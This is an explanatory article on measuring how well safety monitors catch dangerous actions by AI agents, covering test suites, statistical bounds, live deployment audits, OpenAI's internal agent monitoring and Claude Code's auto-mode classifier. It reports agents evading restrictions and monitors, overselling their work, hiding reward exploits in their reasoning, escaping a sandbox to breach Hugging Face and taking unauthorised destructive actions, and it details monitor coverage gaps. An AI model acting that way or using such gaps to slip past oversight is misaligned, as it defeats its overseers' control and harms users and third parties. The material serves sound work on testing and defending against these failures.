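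GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the 17 models tested, but as an automatic gate it would have interrupted two out of every five safe tasks. The last two monitors missed nearly all the unsafe trajectories, partly because their standard prompts cover only the latest message, while an ATBench label covers the whole trajectory. These results are a good reason not to use the two monitors for judging whole trajectories, but they don't measure how well the monitors screen chat messages.

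Even the better miss rates may be too optimistic for a gate, because the monitors read finished trajectories, in which the harm may already be visible. The labels also don't mark the step where an agent went wrong. ATBench therefore can't show whether an alarm would have come in time.

### What a larger suite buys

GPT-5.4 missed about 64 of the 497 unsafe trajectories, which gives a 95% interval for its miss rate of 10% to 16%. Three misses in 20 unsafe trajectories would have given an interval of 5% to 36%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many scenarios.

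A large suite can also give results for each type of risk, although these are much less precise. Suppose a monitor catches all 1,000 dangerous scenarios in a suite that covers 20 risk types equally. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is 0.3%, but each type has only 50 scenarios, so the bound for any one type is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

If the developer wants 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold at once, each needs 99.75% confidence and rises to 11.3%.

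Luck also affects which type looks worst. If a monitor really misses 5% of every type, there is a better than even chance that at least one of the 20 types will show six or more misses in 50 scenarios, a measured rate of at least 12%. The tester can check an apparent weakness with fresh scenarios of that type.

ShieldAgent, another monitor that Li and colleagues tested, caught over 80% of the unsafe trajectories overall but misjudged every trajectory in a subset with long web pages. That failure is too large to be luck, but a small mixed suite could easily have missed it by including no such pages.

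Rare combinations of risks are harder to cover. ATBench's taxonomy allows 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, so its 497 unsafe trajectories must leave at least 623 uncovered, though many combinations may make no sense in practice. A generator lets the tester request a particular combination. If a type of attack makes up 0.1% of real attacks, a tester would need to draw about 3,000 real attacks at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A generator can instead write 59 examples of it, which is enough to support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of such attacks, if it catches all 59 and they are varied enough to count as independent.

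More scenarios won't resolve conflicting results from two suites. GPT-5.2 classified 90.8% of cases correctly on R-Judge, an older suite of 564 records of agent behaviour, but 69.0% on ATBench. Each score has a margin of error under three points, so the gap of nearly 22 points comes from what the suites contain.

### Scenarios that respond to the agent

An ATBench trajectory is a finished text, so it can't show what the agent would do after the monitor blocks an action. Testing that requires a scenario the agent can act in. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of such scenarios. For each of 16 risk types, experts wrote seven complete examples and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more. Automated scoring and rules then selected 60 of the 100 and limited how many resembled each other. With the experts' examples, this gave 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total.

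GPT-5.4 also plays a user who puts pressure on the agent, while simulated tools respond to whatever the agent does. In one scenario, an agent reviews a building permit. A summary lists every inspection as passed, but the source records show the fire-safety inspection is still pending. The agent looks at those records in the first turn, but it finalises the permit after the user mentions the occupancy deadline and asks it not to turn the job into a full review.

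Jia and colleagues ran 12 agents through every scenario under two sets of instructions, which made 25,728 episodes. The main judge, GPT-5.4, rated an average of 47.1% of them unsafe. The study tested no monitors, but a developer could rerun the suite with one in place and compare the unsafe rates. The effective sample size would be much smaller than the number of episodes, because the episodes come from 1,072 scenarios, and GPT-5.4 modelled 960 of those on the experts' 112.

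Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't fully reproduce ambiguous environments, unreliable tools or the tension between finishing a task and staying safe. Unreliable tools could greatly affect the false alarm rate. For example, a monitor might flag an agent for paying twice when it is only retrying a payment after a timeout. The researchers suggest first adding tool failures to the simulator, then moving selected scenarios to test copies of real applications, and finally allowing limited real work, with human approval for any action that could have serious consequences.

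### Testing more often where failure is likely

If failures are rare, most scenarios drawn in their real proportions end without one. Researchers who test self-driving cars and aircraft systems therefore use importance sampling, which means testing risky situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the estimate as

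failure rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum, over all N scenarios, of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the probability of that scenario in real use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one unusual kind of attack makes up 1% of real attacks. A monitor misses 20% of that kind and none of the others, so its true miss rate is 0.2%. A test of 1,000 attacks in their real proportions would produce two misses on average, with a 14% chance of none at all. If the tester suspects the unusual kind and makes it half of the test, the monitor will miss about 100 attacks. Each of those misses gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is

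(1/1,000) × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2%

The standard error falls from 0.14 percentage points to about 0.02. Matching that with real proportions would take about 55,000 attacks.

This works so well only because the tester guessed correctly where the monitor fails. One miss among the other 500 attacks would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and would double the estimate to 0.4%. Even if the monitor catches all 500, the upper bound on its miss rate for those attacks is 0.6%. Adding the upper bounds for the two groups gives about 0.8% overall, which is worse than the 0.63% bound from two misses in 1,000 ordinary draws. Importance sampling can therefore make an estimate much more precise, but it may not support a stronger safety claim unless the tester also runs plenty of ordinary attacks.

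The test must also include every kind of scenario in which the system could fail, since weighting can't correct for failures the test could never produce. The ideal test would draw only failures, in their real proportions, but designing it would require already knowing what it is meant to find out. The cross-entropy method, one practical approach, starts with a batch of scenarios, finds those that came closest to failure, shifts the next batch towards them and repeats. In vehicle tests, closeness to failure usually means the smallest distance between vehicles. For a learned monitor, a tester could use the gap between the monitor's score and its threshold.

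Corso and colleagues list studies that used this method for self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance systems. In their example safety rule for aircraft, a failure occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same time.

### The missing probabilities

Importance sampling needs p(x), the real frequency of each scenario, which testers often don't know. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this is a gap in the testing of self-driving cars. Developers choose risky scenarios because waiting for them on the road could take millions or billions of miles. They may stop testing once the scenarios cover a chosen set of conditions, but they can't work out how likely a crash is from full coverage alone. For that they need the failure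 rate in each type of scenario and that type's share of real driving.

Zhao and colleagues also dispute the idea that chosen scenarios are always better at finding faults. If 1,000 tests are split equally among 20 scenario types, a fault that affects 2% of cases in just one type has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of being missed. If that type makes up 1% of real use, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such cases and miss the fault 82% of the time. If it makes up 30%, the sample would contain about 300 and almost certainly find the fault. Equal coverage is therefore better than random sampling at finding faults in rare situations, but worse in common ones.

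Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Likewise, a developer could fix a monitor to catch hundreds of unusual generated attacks and hardly change its miss rate in use.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a way to write down the missing probabilities. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. In the main example, automatic train operation, these conditions include the weather, track curves, signals and whatever might be on the line. The modeller divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and gives each class a probability.

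Many of these properties depend on each other, as temperature does on the season. The modeller describes each dependency with a simple function and an algorithm calculates the combined probabilities, because a table with a probability for every combination would soon be too large to maintain. A tester can then draw scenarios from the model or reweight existing results, as with p(x)/q(x).

Wiesbrock also gives an approximate formula for the number of tests. For the earlier example of a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, it gives about 1,990 scenarios, close to the exact 1,940. This calculation allows a 5% risk of accepting a monitor at the limit and a 20% risk of rejecting the good one. Swapping the two risks lowers the result to about 1,600, so the tester has to assign the 5% to the risk of accepting a monitor at the limit.

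Ideally, the modeller would keep dividing the classes until the system was equally likely to fail on every case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible but argues that a rough model is better than none. That seems right for railways, where weather records and track plans exist. For attacks on AI agents, many of the probabilities would be guesses, but a developer can still use such a model to state those guesses and see how much changing them affects the result.

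### Simulator error and generator bias

More simulated runs measure the failure rate in the simulator more precisely, but that rate may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for a self-driving car, which has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these figures give only 83%. With 4,000 simulated scenarios and 102 near misses, confidence rises to 91%. If the simulated rate then stayed the same, unlimited runs would raise confidence only to about 92%, because they can't correct the simulator or add to the 500 road scenarios.

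In the example, an improved simulator gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes the check. A further 50,000 runs give a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval is for the simulator, and the check allowed a difference of up to two percentage points, so the rate on the road could easily lie outside it. The check would be weak for a good monitor. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that 500 real attacks will produce no misses to compare with the simulation.

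Language models that write scenarios can introduce a similar bias, because they may favour certain phrasings and plots and miss some kinds of attack. There is some evidence that ATBench's trajectories reflect more than their generator's quirks. When Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 additional generated trajectories, its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Human raters gave the trajectories an average of 4.09 out of 5 for realism. But realistic trajectories can still be rare, and Li and colleagues warn against assuming that the suite's mix matches that of deployed agents.

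The risk is greater when one model does several jobs. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, played the attacker and was the main judge. If a developer tested a monitor based on GPT-5.4 in this way, the monitor and the judge might miss the same dangers, and those misses would not appear in the results. Three other language models mostly gave the same verdicts as GPT-5.4, which is some evidence against errors peculiar to GPT-5.4 but weaker evidence against errors that language models share.

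### Wrong labels

Suppose 2% of the scenarios labelled dangerous are really harmless. A perfect monitor would let them pass, and the tester would count each one as a miss. In a suite of 1,000 scenarios labelled dangerous, that makes 20 apparent misses and an upper bound of 2.9% on the miss rate. With more scenarios, the bound would approach 2% but not go below it.

Wrong labels can also make a worse monitor look better. If e is the share of wrong labels among the scenarios labelled dangerous, then

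apparent miss rate = (1 − e) × true miss rate + e × (1 − false alarm rate)

With e = 2%, a monitor that truly misses 1% of dangers and flags 60% of harmless cases has an apparent miss rate of 0.98% + 0.8%, or about 1.8%. It appears to beat a perfect monitor, which would score 2%, because its false alarms on mislabelled scenarios count as correct detections.

Reviewers auditing ATBench decided that four of the 500 trajectories labelled unsafe were safe. A perfect monitor would therefore have appeared to miss 0.8% of unsafe trajectories, so claiming a miss rate below 1% requires an audit even after two rounds of filtering. However, the reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to notice mistakes.

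The labels for risk types were much less reliable. About a quarter of the unsafe trajectories needed at least one correction. When three other graduate students independently labelled how the agent failed in 50 unsafe trajectories, they agreed with the final label only 67.3% of the time. Miss rates for the 14 categories of failure are therefore uncertain, even for categories with many scenarios.

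A full audit takes a lot of human work. A tester who skips it should check a random sample of the other labels as well as the apparent misses. If the tester checked only the apparent misses, every correction would favour the monitor, and dangerous scenarios wrongly labelled harmless would stay hidden if the monitor let them pass. By the zero-miss rule, a random sample of 299 labels with no errors would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the other labels are wrong.

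## What running the monitor in the live system adds

In live traffic, each situation appears as often as it really occurs, so testers don't have to guess how common it is. But while every scenario in a generated suite comes with a label, which may be wrong, live traffic has none, so the operator has to investigate an action to find out whether it was dangerous.

### From recorded traffic to full use

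An operator can start by running the monitor on recorded traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports such a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. A language model read each transcript and looked for overselling, where the agent claims its work is more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission. The model found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and severe overselling in 1.8%.

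Such a study gives the operator a rough idea of how often a danger occurs, which an invented suite can't provide. The two percentages may be too low, though, because the researchers concentrated on removing false alarms. They used a second model to try to refute every severe verdict, but checked for misses only against a small set of hand-labelled transcripts.

The next stage is shadow deployment, in which the monitor runs on live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without enforcing them. This tests the monitor with current users, the current version of the agent and the data the live system actually sends. The operator can then enable blocking on a small share of the traffic, and later on all of it.

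*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber runs a monitor on its customer-facing agents in the live system. The monitor checks each request before the agent receives it and each reply before the user does, and blocks whatever falls outside the agent's job. A new policy (a list of what to allow and block) must pass offline tests before it runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic. It then takes effect in a limited rollout before becoming the active policy. The policy stays the same through all these stages, and if results get worse, Uber keeps or restores the previous one.

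In shadow mode, Uber compares the new policy's verdicts with those of the active one. Pal and colleagues warn against treating the disagreements as error rates, since either policy could be wrong, and both could be wrong even when they agree. To measure errors, they have a stronger model judge the same interactions without seeing the monitor's verdict. Independent adjudication then decides the cases where the model and the monitor disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree.

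They report that in production the monitor wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. The best version's rates on their benchmark were 3.6% and 4.7%. They give no sample sizes for the production rates. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor wrongly allows under 2% takes at least 149 independent cases that it should block, with none wrongly allowed.

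### Faults that offline scenarios don't show

A test suite sends every scenario to the monitor, but a live system may not send it every action. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that most agent systems go live only partly integrated, and that more of their failures come from defects in how the parts fit together than from mistakes on individual tasks. For example, an agent might access a database through a new tool that nobody connected to the monitor. If a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions it receives but receives only 75% of them, it catches 67.5% overall, and offline tests would not show that drop.

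Some gaps in Uber's monitor are by design. It doesn't inspect the tool calls an agent makes between the request and the reply. Its server also rejects prompts above a length limit before the model reads them, and these long prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. If the system blocks them and most are harmless, the limit turns away more legitimate users than the monitor's mistakes do. If the system lets them through, 2.1% of traffic goes unchecked. The benchmark's longest message had 152 words, so testing on it couldn't have revealed this problem.

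The monitor's delay also depends on live conditions. At five requests per second, 99% of calls to Uber's monitor finished within 77 milliseconds on one processor. At 50 per second, 99% finished within 104 milliseconds. Uber's limit is 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. If an operator lets actions proceed when the monitor is late, it has to count them as unmonitored, and they will be most common when the system is busiest.

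A monitor may also lack the context it needs. The author of a scenario normally includes the facts that decide the verdict, but in live use the user's permission may be in an earlier conversation or a company policy. An action that looks like an attack may be part of an authorised security test. Shadow deployment reveals these problems as false alarms if reviewers can find the missing facts.

Only a monitor that actually blocks actions can show how agents and users respond to a block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed but that appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. The model sometimes kept looking for a way around a restriction where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session.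 The user then decides whether to let the agent continue.

OpenAI tested this monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The same situations had prompted the new safeguards, so this was closer to checking that known failures had been fixed than to a held-out test. Since restoring access, OpenAI has tuned the monitor to interrupt users less often.

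That tuning matters for safety as well as convenience, because users decide whether a flagged action goes ahead. If the monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and users approve half of those, 55% of dangerous actions still take effect.

### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose an agent system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it catches 90 dangerous actions and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

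90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

More generally, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous,

precision = d × (1 − miss rate) / [d × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − d) × false alarm rate]

The same monitor has a very different precision in a test suite, where dangerous cases are common.

| Where the monitor runs | Dangerous share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases | 50% | 98.9% |
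| Coding sessions with severe evasion as common as in SWE-chat | 1.9% | 64% |
| The million actions above | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Catching the other ten dangerous actions would raise precision in the last row only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless actions. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Few test suites contain that many harmless cases, but a busy live system supplies them quickly. Shadow deployment is therefore a good way to measure the false alarm rate, especially since people need to review only the cases the monitor flags.

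Reviewing all 10,089 alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. An operator can reduce the work with a second, more thorough monitor that reviews only the flagged actions. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 46%, but the miss rate for the two monitors together rises to 14.5%. These figures probably overstate the second monitor's performance, because the harmless actions that the first one flagged are likely to be harder than average to classify.

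A test of the live system should count a catch only if somebody, or an automatic block, acted on the alarm in time. People who see mostly false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists this "alert fatigue" among the field's open problems. Real warnings can also go unused. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

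The operator also can't judge the monitor from the number of alarms. If the monitor in the example stopped catching any dangerous actions, alarms would fall from 10,089 to 9,999. Chance alone makes a count of that size vary by about 100, so nobody watching the total would notice the drop.

An operator learns even less about misses from a small rollout. If the monitor can at first block actions in only 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 actions, that traffic will include one dangerous action on average and has a 37% chance of including none. It will also produce about 100 false alarms, enough for the operator to learn how users react to being blocked.

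### The misses that nobody reviews

Reviewers normally look only at flagged actions. In the example, they would find the 90 catches but have no reason to look at the ten misses, which are among the 989,911 unflagged actions. The operator would know how many dangerous actions the monitor caught but not how many there were, so they couldn't calculate the miss rate.

Suppose the operator takes a random sample of 3,000 unflagged actions, reviews them carefully and finds nothing dangerous. By the zero-miss rule, up to 0.1% of unflagged actions could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. That is about 990 misses, so the guaranteed share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches is only

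90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

The monitor actually catches 90%, but this audit can't show that. Only ten of the nearly one million actions were misses, so a sample of 3,000 had a 97% chance of containing none. If the sample had contained one, the estimated total would have been about 330 misses, far more than the actual ten.

To show that the monitor caught at least 80% of the dangerous actions, the operator would need to review more than 120,000 unflagged actions and find no dangerous ones. That plan would probably fail, because a sample of that size has nearly a three in four chance of including at least one of the ten dangerous actions the monitor missed.

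Language models make much larger audits practical. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI now sends a random 5% of the activity that its first monitoring layer did not flag to a second layer for review. In the example, 5% would be about 49,500 actions. If none of them were dangerous, the upper limit on misses would be about 58, and the lower limit on the share of dangerous actions the monitor caught would be 61%.

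That guarantee holds only if the reviewer recognises every dangerous action it reads. If the reviewer is a model that overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to about 118 misses and the guarantee falls to 43%. If the model overlooks the same dangerous actions as the monitor, the audit may find no misses, however many there are.

### Ways to look for misses

A targeted audit looks where misses are most likely, for example among actions that scored just below the monitor's threshold. OpenAI had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user had become unhappier, and found that conversations with such signs were roughly twice as likely to contain problems with the model's behaviour. If a clue of the same strength applied to the million actions, a reviewer would still read about 50,000 of them for each miss found.

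A better clue to where the misses are would help reviewers find more of them, but it would not put a much tighter limit on the total. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores contain eight of the ten misses, and reviewers find all eight. The operator can now fix those faults, but about 980,000 actions remain unchecked. Even if reviewers checked a random sample of 3,000 of these and found no misses, they could not rule out about 980 misses among the remaining actions. The targeted audit supports a claim about the total only if we assume that few misses lie outside the places searched.

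Operators can also plant dangerous actions in the live stream and count how many the monitor catches. Because they know the total, the ordinary binomial formula applies. If they plant 59 independent cases and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate for such cases is below 5%. Planted cases also test the rest of the alert process, including whether the alert reaches the person on duty and whether that person still takes it seriously after a hundred false alarms.

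With a miss rate below 5%, the 90 real catches would imply at most about five real misses, compared with 990 from the random audit. This limit holds only if the monitor finds real dangers as easily as planted ones. The assumption fails if the planted cases all go through the standard tools while real trouble starts somewhere else, or if they imitate attacks the developers already know. Planted cases also have to be harmless, and a decoy file or test account may be recognisable as one.

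User reports are a third source of evidence. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends giving users a way to report unexpected behaviour and matching each report to the recorded trajectory. The operator can then check whether the monitor had flagged the behaviour. If users report 20 dangerous actions and the monitor had flagged 18 of them, its estimated catch rate is 90%. If the monitor caught 90 dangerous actions overall, the estimated number that occurred is 90 / 0.9 = 100.

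This method, which ecologists use to count animals by catching them twice, assumes that users are no more likely to report actions the monitor flags than ones it misses. Blatant misconduct probably breaks that assumption because it is easier for both users and the monitor to detect. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 blatant dangerous actions and 10 of 100 subtle ones. If users report 20 of the blatant actions and none of the subtle ones, the monitor will typically have flagged 18 of those 20. The method would then estimate a catch rate of 90%, although the monitor caught only 100 of the 200 actions, or 50%.

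### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its staff's coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls. It reviewed each session after it ended, so it could alert people but not block anything. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had separately reported, along with some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

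These numbers are good evidence about false alarms at the moderate level. If there were 20 million trajectories and all 1,000 alerts were false, the false alarm rate would be only 0.005%. People can review 1,000 alerts over five months. The monitor also found real problems. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them.

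The absence of top-severity alerts is much weaker evidence about how often such misconduct occurred. A monitor that missed 90% of cases would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 28 cases, so roughly that many could have gone undetected. A monitor that couldn't recognise such misconduct at all would have raised no alerts however many cases there were.

The monitor's agreement with the employees' reports is encouraging, but those reports mostly cover misconduct that people could see. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged every case in 10 independent reports, it could still miss up to 26% of the kinds of case that employees report. With 50 reports, it could miss up to 5.8%. Calculating a miss rate from the deliberate testing would require the number of attempts that raised no alert as well as the number of alerts.

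OpenAI did not claim to have measured the miss rate. According to Tarre, OpenAI thought it couldn't yet do so with confidence on open-ended live traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. Its latest monitor caught everything in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several ways.

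Gaps in coverage were a more immediate problem. The March monitor covered all but 0.1% of internal coding traffic, but OpenAI also ran agents elsewhere. The Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where the misalignment monitors were not switched on, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had not monitored every training run or other use of models with tools.

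*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system from inside, partly to estimate how much agent activity it covered. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. That figure is second-hand and describes the system on or before 21 July. It would be compatible with 99.9% coverage of coding agents, because coding was only part of the traffic.

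OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and divided it into layers. Probes, like the ones built for Gemini, screen most activity using little computing, and language models then investigate what the probes flag. For internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs, a language model reviews the activity directly, without probes screening it first. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

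OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming among the ways OpenAI tests the new system. NDTV Profit reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. This is only one incident, and OpenAI knew about it when it strengthened the system. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

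A catch during a live training run in September is better evidence that the whole process works. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. One catch isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, but it tested the alert and the human response on an incident nobody had staged.

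Further training can also make an agent harder to monitor. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, according to NDTV Profit. If training penalised whatever the monitor flagged, a model might learn to conceal its misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when the monitor flags a training sample. This removes one incentive to hide, but a catch rate measured before further training may still be wrong afterwards, so developers have to rerun the planted cases after each major round.

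## One deployed monitor under several kinds of test

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve most actions first. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks them instead. Since March 2026, Anthropic and several outside groups have tested this monitor on real actions, invented attacks and ambiguous requests. They reported miss rates from 5.7% to 81%.

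### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes which actions the classifier checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

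The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) with more than twenty default rules about what to block. In the first stage, it gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material in a second stage, reasoning step by step before making the final decision. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage let through. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person has to take over.

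The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It withholds tool output because hostile instructions usually arrive that way. A separate probe scans the tool output and warns the agent if it finds anything suspicious.

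Anthropic published three test results along with this description. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added four more results in August. In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's design with another company's model as the classifier.

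| Published in 2026 | Test | Version | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Work by Anthropic's staff | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% false alarms |
| March | Real overeager actions | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| March | Synthetic data leaks | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% missed |
| April | Ambiguous requests, by Ji and colleagues | Auto mode in April, agent on Sonnet 4.6 | 142 dangerous actions from 128 prompts | 81.0% missed |
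| August | Comparison with paid testers | Not stated | 1,053 planted commands | 11% missed by auto mode, 86.4% by testers |
| August | Attacks by Apollo Research | Before and after hardening | Attacks, number not stated | 12% missed before, 7% after |
| August | Flagged real sessions | Versions in use in May and June | Sessions, number not stated | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval |
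| August | Prompt injection, by Trajectory Labs | Claude Code 2.1.205 | 720 attempts per model, from 72 scenarios | No attack succeeded |
| October | Two benchmarks, by Wu and colleagues | Auto mode's rules with GPT-5.6 Luna as classifier | 682 tasks and 102 tasks | Harm in 14.8% and 62.7% |

### Anthropic's results in March

Auto mode blocked about 40 of the 10,000 harmless tool calls, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% for the false alarm rate. The estimate is precise for work at Anthropic, but other companies' work may differ. Even at this low rate, the classifier has a 33% chance of blocking at least one of 100 harmless actions in a long session. Anthropic argues that users can live with this because a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

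In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and called this evidence that the classifier was useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous. The figure would be much more informative if somebody had reviewed a sample of those blocks.

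The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Employees had refused them at the time, or someone had flagged them later. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52, with a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The interval is wide because the set is small. Anthropic explains that there are few cases because each one requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record and label it.

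Anthropic tuned the first stage on the 52 actions and also used them to choose what information the classifier receives, so they weren't a held-out test. The miss rate on new actions of the same kind could therefore be higher than 17%.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

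The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It could be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. If the 17% is also an average, the number of misses may not be exactly nine, but the interval would still be about as wide because there are only 52 different actions.

Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but auto mode then let through roughly ten more of every hundred overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more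 harm than good.

The 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower interval, about 4.3% to 7.3%, but they all concern data leaks, so they don't measure how often the classifier misjudges permission to delete a branch or restart a service.

Anthropic calls auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

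### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a benchmark of requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target isn't. Its four tasks are deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. For each task, they wrote 32 prompts that varied in how specific the request was, how many targets it could match and how much damage a mistake could do. In one example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also runs other people's jobs. A fixed policy determines which targets the user has authorised.

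The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were dangerous because they went beyond that authorisation. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, or 81.0%. The 95% interval, which allows for some actions coming from the same prompt, is 73.8% to 87.4%. The upper end of the March interval was about 30%, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the classifier never saw some of the dangerous actions.

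| Actions | Dangerous | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |

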